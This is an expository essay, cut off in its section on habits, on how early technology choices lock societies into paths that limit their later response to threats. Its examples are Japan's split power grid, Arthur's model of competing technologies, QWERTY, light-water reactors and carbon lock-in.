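# Sociotechnical path dependencies: how near-term technology choices affect a society's ability to handle later threats

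## What a sociotechnical path dependency is

A sociotechnical path dependency arises when a society adopts a technology and builds equipment, rules, skills and businesses around it that later limit the society's options. These limits can matter most in an emergency, because the people who chose the technology were usually solving an everyday problem and had no reason to think about the emergency.

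Japan's electricity supply is a clear example of path dependency. In 1895 the utility Tokyo Electric Light installed alternating-current generators from the German firm AEG, which ran at 50 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second). Two years later Osaka Electric Light installed American machines from General Electric, which ran at 60 Hz. Scholars usually trace the country's division into a 50 Hz east and a 60 Hz west to these two purchases, according to Xia's *Electric Grid of Japan before the Great Depression* (2024). Power companies were small and local, and the two utilities chose their generators for ordinary commercial reasons. There is no technical reason to prefer either frequency, according to The Japan Times (2011).

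On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out a large part of eastern Japan's generating capacity. Tokyo went through ten days of rolling blackouts while power stations in the west had capacity to spare. Electricity could cross between the east and the 60 Hz west only through three converter stations, which together could carry 1,130 megawatts (MW), according to Haarscher, Bruner and colleagues (2014), in *The Japanese Electricity System 15 months After March 11th 2011*. By their figures, the six utilities in the 60 Hz zone had about 115 gigawatts (GW) of capacity in fiscal 2010, and their peak demands added up to about 99 GW. That margin was about fourteen times what the converters could carry, though not all of it would have been available on a given day.

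Cases like this raise three questions. How do choices become so entrenched that a country still lives with them a century later? How do they affect its later defences? And what can people do about them, before or after they become entrenched?

### Path dependence and lock-in

A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations, rules, skills and infrastructure that make it work. The historian Thomas Hughes developed the idea in *Networks of Power* (1983), a study of electrification, and Xia applies it to Japan. The Japanese grid of the 1920s included turbines and transmission lines, privately owned utilities fighting over customers, a Ministry of Communications that encouraged them to compete, and bondholders in New York and London. Anyone who wanted a single frequency had to replace generators and also get the utilities, the ministry and the bondholders to cooperate.

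Path dependence means that the outcome of a process depends on the order of earlier events, and not only on present costs and preferences. People use the term for both a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that past decisions constrain present ones, which hardly anyone would deny, but it predicts little. The strong claim is that a process had several possible stable outcomes and early events determined which one occurred, so a different sequence of early events would have produced a different outcome that also lasted. Electrical frequency fits the strong claim fairly well. Germany settled on 50 Hz and the United States on 60 Hz, and both standards have lasted, as has Japan's mixture of the two.

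One force that holds a stable outcome in place is increasing returns to adoption, where each new adopter makes a technology more attractive to the next. In economists' formal models of this feedback, a small early lead can decide a whole market. In 1908 the Japanese ministry recommended 50 Hz generators to Ujikawa Electric Power, a new company that planned to supply Osaka and Kyoto from what was then the country's largest hydropower plant. Ujikawa refused, which Xia considers quite rational, since 50 Hz had little market outside Tokyo. When the company began to supply power in 1913, 60 percent of installed capacity in Osaka ran at 60 Hz and 12 percent at 50 Hz. Every large plant that followed the local majority gave the next buyer more reason to do the same.

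Lock-in occurs when an established technology persists, even where a better option exists, because leaving it would cost too much or need too much coordination. The switching cost is what users must spend, relearn or rebuild to change technology. When the earthquake of September 1923 blacked out Tokyo, Nagoya and Osaka had power that they could not send, partly because of the difference in frequency. The following year, specialists gathered by the Japanese government estimated that converting the country to 50 Hz would cost 37 million yen and converting it to 60 Hz would cost 24 million. The government could afford neither. It chose 50 Hz in 1942 and 60 Hz in 1945, but after the war it gave priority to restoring generating capacity and dropped unification again.

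Xia uses this record to argue that the usual story, in which the purchases of the 1890s settled everything, is too static. The purchases created the split, but wartime demand, shortage of money and rivalry between utilities preserved it each time somebody later tried to end it. The objection seems right, and it affects how to read the strong claim in general. An early accident may set a society on a path, but the society can often still leave it later, with difficulty, and the history of its refusals to do so explains as much as the accident does.

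It is also not obvious that Japan should have paid for a single frequency. Its electricity supply ranks among the most reliable in the world and great earthquakes are rare, so Xia concludes that the country may not need one. The split causes harm mainly during disasters, and between disasters other spending has always been more urgent. Since 2011 the utilities have kept both frequencies and added converters to move more power between the zones. Imai, Hajiri and colleagues (2026) put converter capacity at 2,100 MW in *The construction and system study of the Higashi-Shimizu frequency converter station*, with another 600 MW due to start operating in 2028. The planned total is 3 GW, according to Hitachi Hyoron, the technical journal of the manufacturer Hitachi. That would equal 5 percent of the Tokyo utility's peak demand in fiscal 2010.

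### Response capacity and the three layers of defence

Response capacity is a society's ability to notice a threat, understand it, decide, act together and recover. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) offers a useful way to break this down. It argues that most harmful events come nowhere near killing everyone because a threat must first get through three layers of defence. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to happen. Response makes a catastrophe that has begun less likely to grow into a severe global one. Resilience makes a global catastrophe less likely to end in extinction. The boundaries between these layers are blurred, and one measure may help at several of them. For a city or a power grid, "resilience" has a broader meaning, the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it.

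The scheme has a simple arithmetic. For a given threat, let *c* be the probability that it gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* the probability that this catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the probability that the global catastrophe then causes extinction. The probability of extinction from that threat is

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

With invented values of 10, 20 and 5 percent, *p* is 0.1 percent. A technology that doubles *g* by hampering response also doubles *p*, even though it starts no catastrophe itself. A technology that raises all three factors by half multiplies *p* by about 3.4. The same technology may also affect *p* for many threats at once, since a society meets a pandemic and a volcanic winter with much the same communications, transport and government. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave interactions between the layers out of their analysis, which is a limitation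 here because a technology can strengthen one layer and weaken another.

Asteroid detection is the standard example for prevention. Surveys scan for objects whose orbits cross the Earth's, and people have a chance to deflect one only if a survey has found it.

Automation can weaken a society's response to a disaster. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect that as automation spreads, larger systems will run with no human in the loop, with more opportunities for damage to cascade before anyone intervenes. They also warn against plans that the disaster itself would disable, such as instructions for a power cut that exist only on a computer.

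Resilience depends a good deal on food. People with several years of stored food can survive a long interruption of farming and trade, but a region that specialises in other things and imports its food may not. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that growing specialisation and global interdependence may be gradually reducing this resilience, without any conspicuous event. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which places are most resilient to global catastrophes, likewise lists self-sufficiency and decentralisation among the factors that help against many different threats. But it also finds that Australia, which is resilient in the widest range of scenarios, would still need international trade and cooperation. The Japanese case also shows the value of connection, since Tokyo suffered from having too little of it in 2011. Links between regions can carry help or spread failures, and which matters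 more depends on the threat.

The weak link between Japan's zones, the dependency that deepened the blackouts in March 2011, also made the recovery by summer somewhat easier. Because the Tokyo utility could import so little power, it had kept reserve plants of its own, which Haarscher and colleagues give as one reason it could raise output so quickly after the disaster. By mid-July it had recovered about 11 GW through repairs, the restart of a mothballed station and emergency generators, and it gained more by running its existing thermal plants harder.

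### Direct harm, indirect harm and risk factors

Direct harm is damage caused by a technology's own operation, failure or misuse, such as the nuclear accident at Fukushima Daiichi that followed the tsunami. Indirect harm is damage that arises because a technology has made some other threat more likely or harder to handle, as the frequency split did. An inspector in the 1890s would have found nothing dangerous in either the German or the American generators.

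Both can come from the same technology. After the accident, local governments used their veto to stop reactors elsewhere in Japan from restarting after maintenance. According to Haarscher and colleagues, only 22 of the country's 54 reactors were operating in May 2011, and the last of them shut down a year later. Because Japan relied on nuclear power, a failure at one plant had led to a national shortage of electricity.

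Some of the literature on path dependence is about existential catastrophes. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. *What is existential security?* explains that the category also includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a dystopia from which it never escapes. Japan's blackouts were not existential catastrophes, and most path dependencies will never lead to one.

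Ord's concept of an existential risk factor connects the two scales. A risk factor is a condition that makes existential catastrophe from other sources more likely without itself being such a catastrophe. He took the idea from public health, where researchers count deaths from cancer and heart disease but also ask how much ill health of every sort would disappear if nobody smoked. His main example is war between great powers. Humanity could survive such a war intact, but the war, or even the threat of it, would make governments more likely to use nuclear weapons, rush new weapons into service and stop cooperating against pandemics.

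Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe the same pattern on a small scale. A terrorist attack at one airport diverted aircraft to another, which became so crowded that planes could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Two of them collided on the runway in the deadliest accident in aviation history. The attack had removed a safeguard against a different danger. An entrenched technology can also remove a safeguard, but less noticeably, because the loss is gradual.

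Lock-in could also lead to extinction more directly, though this is speculative. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use "capability risk" to mean the permanent loss of an ability that a society needs to survive. One of their examples is a move to a social structure that cannot adapt to new circumstances. They think the consequences might take hundreds or thousands of years to play out, and they offer no historical example.

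Disasters short of extinction may be reason enough to pay attention to path dependencies. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the evidence, rates extinction from exogenous threats, those that humans do not cause, as extremely unlikely. It finds it unclear whether nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could plausibly kill everyone. But it also argues that a civilisation that handles those dangers well would have better resources, coordination and foresight for meeting any threat that could. On that argument, response capacity is worth protecting even if none of the familiar dangers is existential.

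### Path dependence that protects

Path dependence can also protect a society, because increasing returns and switching costs make a safe standard as hard to abandon as an unsafe one.

Unlike Japan, Germany adopted a common frequency, 50 Hz, as early as the 1900s, through the influence of the manufacturers AEG and Siemens. When the utility RWE built a high-voltage line from the Ruhr to the south in the 1920s, it had to settle disputes with rival states but did not have to convert between frequencies. By Xia's account, 14 million kilowatt-hours flowed north to RWE from Baden and Switzerland in the summer of 1927, and 16 million flowed back in winter. Regions that trade power every season already have the lines they need when one of them runs short.

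Japan failed to standardize its frequency but succeeded with its voltage. In 1914 a government committee recommended one standard of each for long-distance transmission. The voltage standard was in place almost everywhere by the end of the 1920s, and the government had raised it during the First World War to keep up with demand. So a standard can be firmly established and still be improved. Good planning explains only part of the difference between Germany and Japan. AEG and Siemens were selling machines in Germany, much as AEG was in Tokyo, and Germany's common frequency depended a good deal on which firms happened to dominate its market.

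## How early adoption decides which technology prevails

Ujikawa Electric Power chose 60 Hz largely because its customers' region already ran on 60 Hz. Buyers in many markets reason the same way, and the economist W. Brian Arthur modeled what happens when they do. His model first appeared in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). According to Arthur's *Increasing Returns*, four leading journals rejected the paper over six years before the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989.

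### Arthur's model of competing technologies

Two technologies, A and B, do the same job. People adopt one at a time, each when their old equipment wears out, so nobody can wait to see which technology does better. Half of them, whom Arthur calls type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. Each person chooses whichever technology offers them more at that moment and keeps it.

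Both technologies become more attractive with use, because makers learn from experience or because a standard is more useful when others share it. Nobody owns either technology, so no firm can cut its price to win early customers. An observer knows everything about this market except the order in which people arrive, so to the observer each newcomer is as likely to be an R as an S. Arthur calls whatever determines the order "historical small events", which have causes that the observer cannot see.

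Let *d* be A's lead, the number of A's adopters minus the number of B's. Suppose an R likes A better by *u* units, an S likes B better by *v* units, and each earlier adopter adds *r* units to a technology's payoff. (Arthur lets *r* differ between the two types.) For an R, A is worth *u* + *rd* more than B. For an S, it is worth *rd* − *v* more. An R therefore chooses B when *d* is below −*u*/*r*, and an S chooses A when *d* is above *v*/*r*.

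Take an example in which R prefers A by 2 units, S prefers B by 3, and each earlier adopter adds 0.5. The thresholds are −4 and 6. A newcomer exactly at a threshold is indifferent, and the example assumes that such a person follows their natural preference. The choices then look like this:

| A's lead over B | R chooses | S chooses |
|---|---|---|
| −5 or lower | B | B |
| −4 to 6 | A | B |
| 7 or higher | A | A |

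With each new adopter, A's lead goes up or down by one with equal probability, until B leads by 5 or A leads by 7. Everyone after that chooses the leading technology, which extends its lead. The process before that point is what mathematicians call the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler with 5 coins plays fair tosses against an opponent with 7 until one of them has none left.

Let *P*(*d*) be the probability that A prevails when its lead is *d*. Since the next adopter is equally likely to move the lead either way,

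*P*(*d*) = ½ *P*(*d* − 1) + ½ *P*(*d* + 1)

Each value lies midway between its neighbours, so *P* rises in a straight line from 0 at a lead of −5 to 1 at a lead of 7:

*P*(*d*) = (*d* + 5) / 12

Before anyone has adopted either technology, A's chance of prevailing is 5/12, or about 42 percent. In general, if B locks in with a lead of *m* and A with a lead of *n*, A prevails with probability *m*/(*m* + *n*).

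The expected number of further adoptions before lock-in, *T*(*d*), can be found in a similar way. It equals one plus the average of *T*(*d* − 1) and *T*(*d* + 1), and it is zero at both ends. The solution is (*d* + 5)(7 − *d*), which gives 35 adoptions from an even start, but there is a 1 in 32 chance that the first five people are all S, which locks in B after only five adoptions.

The first few adopters strongly influence the outcome. If the first three are all R, A's chance of prevailing rises to two thirds, and if they are all S, it falls to one sixth. The order in which adopters arrive can matter more than how many there are of each type. If five S arrive first and a hundred R follow, all 105 end up with B, but if the hundred R come first, all end up with A.

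The worse technology can also win. If the payoffs are in money, it would be better overall in this example for everyone to use B, since each S gains 3 units from it and each R loses only 2, but A still wins five times out of twelve. Underlying demand also affects the outcome. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the formula for unequal numbers of the two types, and if 55 percent of newcomers are R, A's probability of winning rises from 42 to about 70 percent. Chance therefore has the most influence when the two sides are closely matched.

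Arthur also used the model to examine what governments can do. When A has just reached a lead of 7, an S values it only 0.5 units more than B, so a subsidy for B slightly above 0.5 would make that person choose B. Twenty adoptions later, A's advantage is 10.5 units for an S and 15.5 for an R. A subsidy below 10.5 then has no effect, while one above 15.5 makes everybody choose B and, if it lasts, eventually drives A out. Arthur concluded that a government with a clear favourite should support it at the outset. That is also when the government knows least about the technologies, a difficulty known as the Collingridge dilemma.

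### When returns do not increase

If earlier adoptions don't affect the payoffs, every R adopter always chooses A and every S adopter always chooses B. A's lead over B still fluctuates and can become large, but it grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of adopters. It therefore shrinks towards zero as a share of the market, and each technology ends up with half.

With diminishing returns, each adoption makes a technology less attractive to the next person. Hydroelectric power works like this, because the best dam sites are used first. If each earlier adopter in the example subtracted 0.5 units instead of adding them, an R would switch to B once A led by more than 4, and an S would switch to A once B led by more than 6. These switches would keep A from ever leading by more than 5 and B by more than 7, so after a thousand adoptions each technology would have between 49.5%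 and 50.5% of the market. The order of arrival would hardly matter, and a small subsidy could still change some choices.

Much therefore depends on whether returns keep increasing. Arthur points out that two technologies can share the market if the benefits of experience run out and the payoffs level off before anyone's preference has switched. Cotton manufacturers used two kinds of spinning machine side by side until the 1920s, because one was more efficient and the other could handle more grades of cotton. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits Arthur with attaching conditions to the belief that markets choose the best technology. Arthur wrote in 1983 that it remained to be proven whether his results applied to any part of the real economy.

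### The QWERTY keyboard

David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) is the best-known attempt to show such a case, on the keyboard layout that most people still use. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its typebars, the metal arms carrying the letters, hit the paper from below, out of the typist's sight, and often jammed when struck in quick succession. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took on manufacturing the typewriter, and its mechanics finished the layout.

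The United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Some competitors had designed typewriters without typebars, which prevented typebar jams, and sold them with a layout called the Ideal. Its home row held ten letters that can make over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

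David attributes the outcome to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which teachers first adapted to Remington's keyboard. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and trainees wanted to learn the keyboard that offices had. He calls this technical interrelatedness, since a typewriter was worth little without someone trained on it. The system also had economies of scale, because it became cheaper to use as more people adopted it. Finally, investment in training was nearly irreversible. Typists could not easily unlearn a layout, so manufacturers, who could rearrange their keys cheaply, switched to the one typists already knew.

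David added that the industry had standardised on the wrong system. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the Dvorak keyboard, a layout from the 1930s, paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this in 1990. The economic historian Puffert, in his survey of the debate, writes that they showed the dramatic claims for Dvorak rested on dubious experiments and cited studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10 percent. Puffert accepts Liebowitz and Margolis's conclusion that retraining would cost more than it gained.

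QWERTY also suited the early machines very well. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, the economist Neil Kay counted how often typing *A Tale of Two Cities* on an 1896 Remington would have used two neighbouring typebars in succession. With QWERTY this happened 158 times, or about once in 860 words. It would have happened 9,649 times with an alphabetical layout and 5,099 times with Dvorak. Kay concludes that QWERTY succeeded on technical merit, not by historical accident.

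His counts are good evidence that Sholes solved the problem he had, but they do not explain why QWERTY spread to machines that did not have the problem, which is what David was trying to explain. Liebowitz and Margolis suggested that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but Puffert notes that they gave no evidence that any did when it mattered. David's account of how QWERTY won therefore remains plausible but unproven, while his claim that it is a costly mistake has mostly failed. QWERTY did outlive the reason for its design. Arthur thought this was the most common kind of lock-in in practice, where people sensibly choose a technology for the conditions of the day and then the conditions change.

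### Light-water reactors

The same questions arise with nuclear reactors, where more is at stake. Most reactors need a moderator, which slows neutrons to sustain the chain reaction, and a coolant, which carries heat away. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Heavy-water reactors use water containing deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, and other designs use graphite as the moderator and a gas as the coolant. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argued that light water came to dominate because the US Navy adopted it early for submarines.

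Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge of the Navy's programme, chose light water before other studies were complete. When the government turned to civilian power, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the national nuclear programme, wanted more research before building a first large plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, but it lost the argument. Shippingport also used light water, and Rickover hoped to apply what he learned there to a future aircraft carrier. By the end of 1960 the Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had another 33 under construction. Its two main suppliers, Westinghouse and General Electric, had finished or begun eight power reactors in the United States and Europe.

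Nobody knew at the time which reactor design was best for power stations. Cowan cites a review of 1950s cost studies that put the cost of electricity at 6.4 and 6.8 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour for two light-water designs, 6.5 for a fast breeder reactor, and 10.3 for a sodium-graphite reactor. The reviewer warned that even the difference between the lowest and highest figures might be within the margin of error.

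Public money reduced the risk for early buyers. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about 20 percent of federal research spending just after the war, and power reactors took around 40 percent of its research budget on average. The Price-Anderson Act also protected the industry from much of its liability for accidents. The study estimates that, up to 2005, this protection was worth at least as much as all the Commission's spending on civilian reactor research from 1954 to 1972, though it calls such estimates highly uncertain. These subsidies supported nuclear power in general, but American subsidies to Europe covered only reactor types tested in the United States, which helped light water against the French gas-graphite design.

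The manufacturers then offered plants at a fixed price and bore any unforeseen costs. General Electric promised that its Oyster Creek plant, announced in 1963, would produce electricity at 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, 60 percent below the Commission's figure from the previous year. American utilities ordered 13 stations between 1962 and 1965. Europeans became convinced by these orders that light water worked, and their willingness to drop their own designs reassured the Americans.

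In Arthur's model, a technology's payoff rises because people learn from using it. With light-water reactors, much of the rise was in the payoff people expected. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor that had operated for at least a year had a capacity of 200 MW, but the average reactor ordered that year was to have 926 MW. Cowan does cite some evidence of real learning, an estimate that completing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 percent and completing the second cut it by another 4 percent. If the gains fell off that quickly, a rival design might have caught up after only a few plants, though somebody would still have had to pay for them.

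The choice of reactor also affected later energy options. Light-water reactors, the American design, need enriched uranium, so a country that bought them also needed access to an enrichment plant. Heavy-water and some graphite reactors can run on natural uranium. Engineers were already arguing about this in 1957, when a Canadian executive defended natural uranium and a Westinghouse executive defended enriched uranium.

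The effect on safety is more disputed. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. *Technology lock-in accidents*, a 2018 post on the blog Understanding Society, claims that this dependence blocked alternatives that were both safer and cheaper. The concern has a real engineering basis, because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, and most older light-water plants need pumps to remove it. Three such reactors at Fukushima Daiichi melted down after the tsunami cut off power to their cooling systems. Some engineers had long wanted designs that would cool themselves without pumps.

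It is hard to show that another design would have made the world safer. Cowan counts a technology as superior if it would have brought the greatest net benefits had it prevailed, and nobody can observe that for designs that utilities rarely built. The alternatives that did operate provide some evidence. In international figures up to 1987, heavy-water reactors performed better on average than light-water ones, and from the mid-1980s Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors looked more reliable than other types. But reliability is not the same as safety, and the worst nuclear accident so far, at Chernobyl, happened in a graphite-moderated reactor. Cowan makes a good case that light water won before anyone had properly compared the designs. This may have made nuclear power more dangerous, but that claim is much less well supported.

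### The Liebowitz and Margolis critique

In 1995, Liebowitz and Margolis broadened their critique of the QWERTY example into a general argument. They started from another version of Arthur's model, in which everyone has the same preferences. Technology A gives the first adopter a benefit of 10 units, which rises by 1 unit with every ten adoptions. Technology B starts at only 4 units but rises by 3 with every ten adoptions. Each new adopter chooses A because it is better at that moment, and after 90 adoptions A yields 19 units. If they had all chosen B, it would by then yield 31.

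Liebowitz and Margolis replied that people who can foresee the better outcome, and can trade or coordinate with one another, have a strong incentive to reach it. For example, a firm that owned B could sell it below cost at first and raise the price later. With the payoffs above, it would have to compensate only the first twenty customers for choosing B, at a total cost of about 63 units. After that, B would be the better choice even without a discount.

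They went on to divide path dependence into three degrees, according to what it costs:

- In first-degree path dependence, history determines the outcome but nobody loses by it. Which side of the road a country drives on is a plausible example.
- In second-degree path dependence, the outcome turns out worse than some alternative, but people could not have foreseen this, or changing course would cost more than it gained.
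- In third-degree path dependence, people could have had a better outcome at a cost worth paying, and they failed to get it.

They argued that only the last of these is a market failure. They thought it highly unlikely to persist and said that nobody had demonstrated a real example. Japan's two frequencies would probably count as second-degree under this scheme, since unification was expensive and the benefit came mainly in disasters.

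Some evidence counts against the idea that early adoption locks in inferior products. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that VHS cassettes played for longer than Betamax cassettes and that many buyers cared about this, although people often cited VHS's victory as the triumph of an inferior video recorder. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested the idea in the laboratory in 2009 and found no case in which participants stayed with an inferior product, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). Their experiment is useful evidence about how people choose when they can compare two products, but it is less relevant to reactors, which took years to build and whose costs nobody could estimate reliably.

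Britain's small coal wagons, which remained in use until the mid-twentieth century, provide a stronger test. Puffert cites the historian Peter Scott, who estimated that larger, railway-owned wagons and matching equipment would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 percent and earned society a return of about 24 percent. Scott also found that few coal users benefited from the small deliveries that an earlier study had cited in defence of the small wagons. The railways did not replace the wagons because they would have saved little until most of them were gone, and because regulations entitled collieries and other wagon owners to have their wagons carried or to receive compensation. The small wagons were withdrawn after the government nationalised both the coal industry and the railways.

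This looks like third-degree path dependence, but Puffert says it is not certain. Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the regulations earlier, and without that figure no one can show that a remedy would have been worthwhile. Puffert concludes that if even this case does not qualify as third-degree, the second-degree category contains a great deal of serious waste and economists should not dismiss it.

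David, who titled one of his replies *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), rejected the scheme altogether. By Puffert's account, he argued that third-degree path dependence is not a coherent idea and that his critics had misunderstood the issue. Economists who study path dependence had mainly wanted to explain why history affects outcomes, and market failure was secondary. David had already suggested in 1987 that lock-in might come too quickly, before anyone knew what the alternatives were worth.

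Puffert's own reply concerns foresight and draws on the history of railway gauges. George Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway to the gauge he knew from a mining tramway, while his rivals for the contract would have made it about nine and a half inches wider. More than half the world's railways now use Stephenson's gauge, although many engineers would prefer a broader one. The early builders were serving local traffic and could not have known that their lines would later connect. Their choices left later railways with expensive breaks between different gauges, even though the builders were not irrational and the market had not failed.

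Other scholars have asked whether paths arise by accident or people create them on purpose. Kay names Vergne and Durand (2010) among the contributors to this debate. The video recorder case suggests that accident and strategy can both shape a path. JVC and Sony both planned ahead, but JVC shared VHS with other manufacturers while Sony introduced Betamax without major partners. Retailers and film distributors then backed the format they expected to win. Path dependence remained despite the firms' planning because neither could foresee or control everything that followed.

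### Costs to people who come later

The remedy test is most useful for deciding whether a government should step in now. If changing every keyboard would cost more than it saved, the government should leave keyboards alone. But the test does not show that a past choice did no harm. When nobody could have foreseen the damage, Liebowitz and Margolis count the outcome as efficient given what people knew, even though people still suffer the damage.

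Their argument also depends on someone being able to profit from the better technology. The owner of B can recover its early losses because later customers will pay more for it. People not yet born cannot pay today, and neither can those who will someday need a power line or a safer reactor in an emergency no one expects. Some of those at risk will never be customers. Someone who lives near a reactor has no say in which design the utility buys, and the Price-Anderson Act meant that the utility did not face the full cost of an accident.

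The worked example shows that adopters' calculations can omit such people completely. Suppose that A, once everyone used it, would leave each member of the next generation 100 units worse off. This harm would not change the payoffs of R or S, so the market would still lock in once B led by 5 or A led by 7, and A would still win with probability 5/12.

An outcome can therefore pass the test at every stage and still leave a society badly placed. At the start nobody knows enough to object, and by the time anyone does, changing course costs more than the people then alive expect to gain from it. In the case of the coal wagons, changing course was expensive mainly because of the regulations. Under a test that takes existing rules as given, a problem will count as too expensive to fix even when the rules themselves make it expensive.

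## How infrastructure, law and habit make a technology hard to leave

Arthur's model of competing technologies leaves out regulations, like those that protected Britain's small coal wagons, as well as lobbying, apprenticeships and habits. These do much to keep real technologies in place, and fossil energy is the largest example. In the mid-2010s, roughly 80 percent of the energy delivered worldwide came from burning fossil fuels, according to *Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016). The carbon dioxide (CO2) from burning them is the main cause of climate change, so the economy's dependence on them limits how quickly governments can respond to it.

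### Unruh's account of carbon lock-in

Gregory Unruh, who coined the term "carbon lock-in", set out to explain why firms and households were slow to adopt equipment that engineers had found would cut both emissions and costs. Many economic models assume that people already use whatever pays for itself, which implies that this equipment has hidden costs. *Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) cites evidence against this. In 1980 the UK Department of Energy found cost-effective ways to cut the energy used per unit of national output by 20 percent. Ten years later, after the country had made those savings, another study found a further 20 percent. Some of the later savings may have come from newer technology, so the two studies do not prove that people had overlooked them all along.

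Unruh argued that a technology and the institutions governing it grow together and reinforce each other, forming what he called a techno-institutional complex. In electricity, a regulator approves new power stations, and the larger system supplies cheaper and more reliable power. More people connect, inventors find new uses for electricity, and demand rises until the regulator approves more stations. With cars, a government builds roads, people drive more, and their fuel taxes and registration fees pay for more roads.

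Other groups support the system because they depend on its growth. The lobby for American road building included the Portland Cement Association, the Rubber Association of America and the National Paving Brick Association, as well as motorists. Officials who regulate electricity may lose their jobs over a blackout, so they prefer proven equipment. Money also tends to go to established technologies. Between 1952 and 1995, American companies funded nearly 90 percent of their investment from their own earnings, and profitable companies mostly invested in what they already did well.

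Thomas Hughes called this buildup of commitments "momentum" in *Networks of Power*. As electricity spread, manufacturers first invested in plants to make the new machinery. Colleges then taught the technology, research institutes worked on its main problems, and growing numbers of engineers, skilled workers and managers built their careers on it. These people had reason to keep the system growing even if a competing technology offered customers a better product.

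Unruh gave a narrative and simple diagrams, not a formal model, so we cannot use his account to determine how strong each feedback is or when it will weaken. His account does suggest why removing a single obstacle often achieves little. Seto and colleagues, including Unruh, later divided carbon lock-in into infrastructural, institutional and behavioural types.

### Power plants, pipelines and streets

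Power plants stay in use largely because their owners have already paid to build them. *Assessing carbon lock-in* (Erickson, 2015) points out that the technologies causing carbon lock-in may be costly to build but relatively cheap to run. A new competitor must therefore cover its construction and running costs while charging less than the old plant's running costs alone.

A carbon price, which makes emitters pay for each tonne of CO2, can close the gap. Let *N* be the full cost of a megawatt-hour (MWh) from a new carbon-free source, *R* the running cost of a megawatt-hour from the old plant, and *e* the tonnes of CO2 that the old plant emits per megawatt-hour. Replacing the plant makes financial sense once the carbon price reaches

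*p* = (*N* − *R*) / *e*

With invented figures of $70 for *N*, $35 for *R* and 0.9 tonnes for *e*, the price is about $39 per tonne. Seto and colleagues cite estimates of up to $100 per tonne for coal plants and more than $1,000 for petrol and diesel cars. But cars wear out much sooner than coal plants, which can run for more than 50 years. A government can therefore change the car fleet fairly quickly by influencing what people buy next, without making anyone scrap a working car.

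Pipelines, refineries and filling stations support the use of fossil fuels but burn little themselves. Most have little value for any other purpose, so their owners have good reason to oppose a change of fuel.

The longest-lasting infrastructure determines how much energy people need. Houses typically stand for 20 to 30 years in places like China and for more than a century in Australia and New Zealand. Street layouts can last for hundreds or thousands of years, and a city built around driving still requires long journeys whatever powers the cars. Boilers and air conditioners are much easier to change because owners replace them fairly often. Major renovations come about every 20 years in the United States and every 40 in Europe, and owners can use them to add insulation without paying for separate building work.

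### Laws and the groups that defend them

Seto and colleagues argue that institutional lock-in is more deliberate than infrastructural lock-in. The groups that win a political fight usually want to write rules that will last. As they prosper under those rules, they have more money to spend defending them. Governments may even pay to preserve a system they know is harmful. Unruh cites an estimate from the 1990s that governments gave fossil fuels $200 billion a year in subsidies.

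The political scientist Paul Pierson gave several reasons why political institutions reinforce themselves. New institutions are expensive to set up, and people have already learned how to work within the old ones. Changing a rule may require many people to act together. When people expect a rule to last, they make plans around it, which gives them a reason to defend it. Pearson (2016), summarising Pierson's argument, says that legally binding rules become hard to change and can let incumbents protect their interests. Political rules are often harder to escape than products in a market, because a solar company cannot choose a different electricity law the way a driver can choose a different car.

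Formal institutions such as laws and government agencies change over decades, according to the economist Oliver Williamson, whom Unruh cites. Unruh (2002) thought escaping carbon lock-in might require forces from outside the system. A crisis can be such a force because it can make politicians willing to reconsider rules they would normally leave alone. The Stockholm Environment Institute's *Breaking the habit of fossil fueled development* gives the 1973 oil embargo as an example. It warns that governments cannot plan on such events and should not wish for them, but reformers can have proposals ready when one occurs.

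The oil crises of the 1970s had different effects in different countries. France invested heavily in nuclear power, whose share of its electricity rose from 25 percent in 1980 to 75 percent in 2012. In Britain the share rose only from 12 to 19 percent. French policy then became entrenched and, by Seto and colleagues' account, neither protests nor the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima appear to have altered it. A crisis can make change possible, but existing institutions and interests still influence which changes follow.

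### Habits and social norms

People deliberately choose how to travel the first few times they go to a new job. With repetition the choice becomes automatic, and they stop looking for information about alternatives. Other routines, such as listening to the news in the car, then strengthen the habit. This is why campaigns to change people's attitudes have done little to change how they travel.

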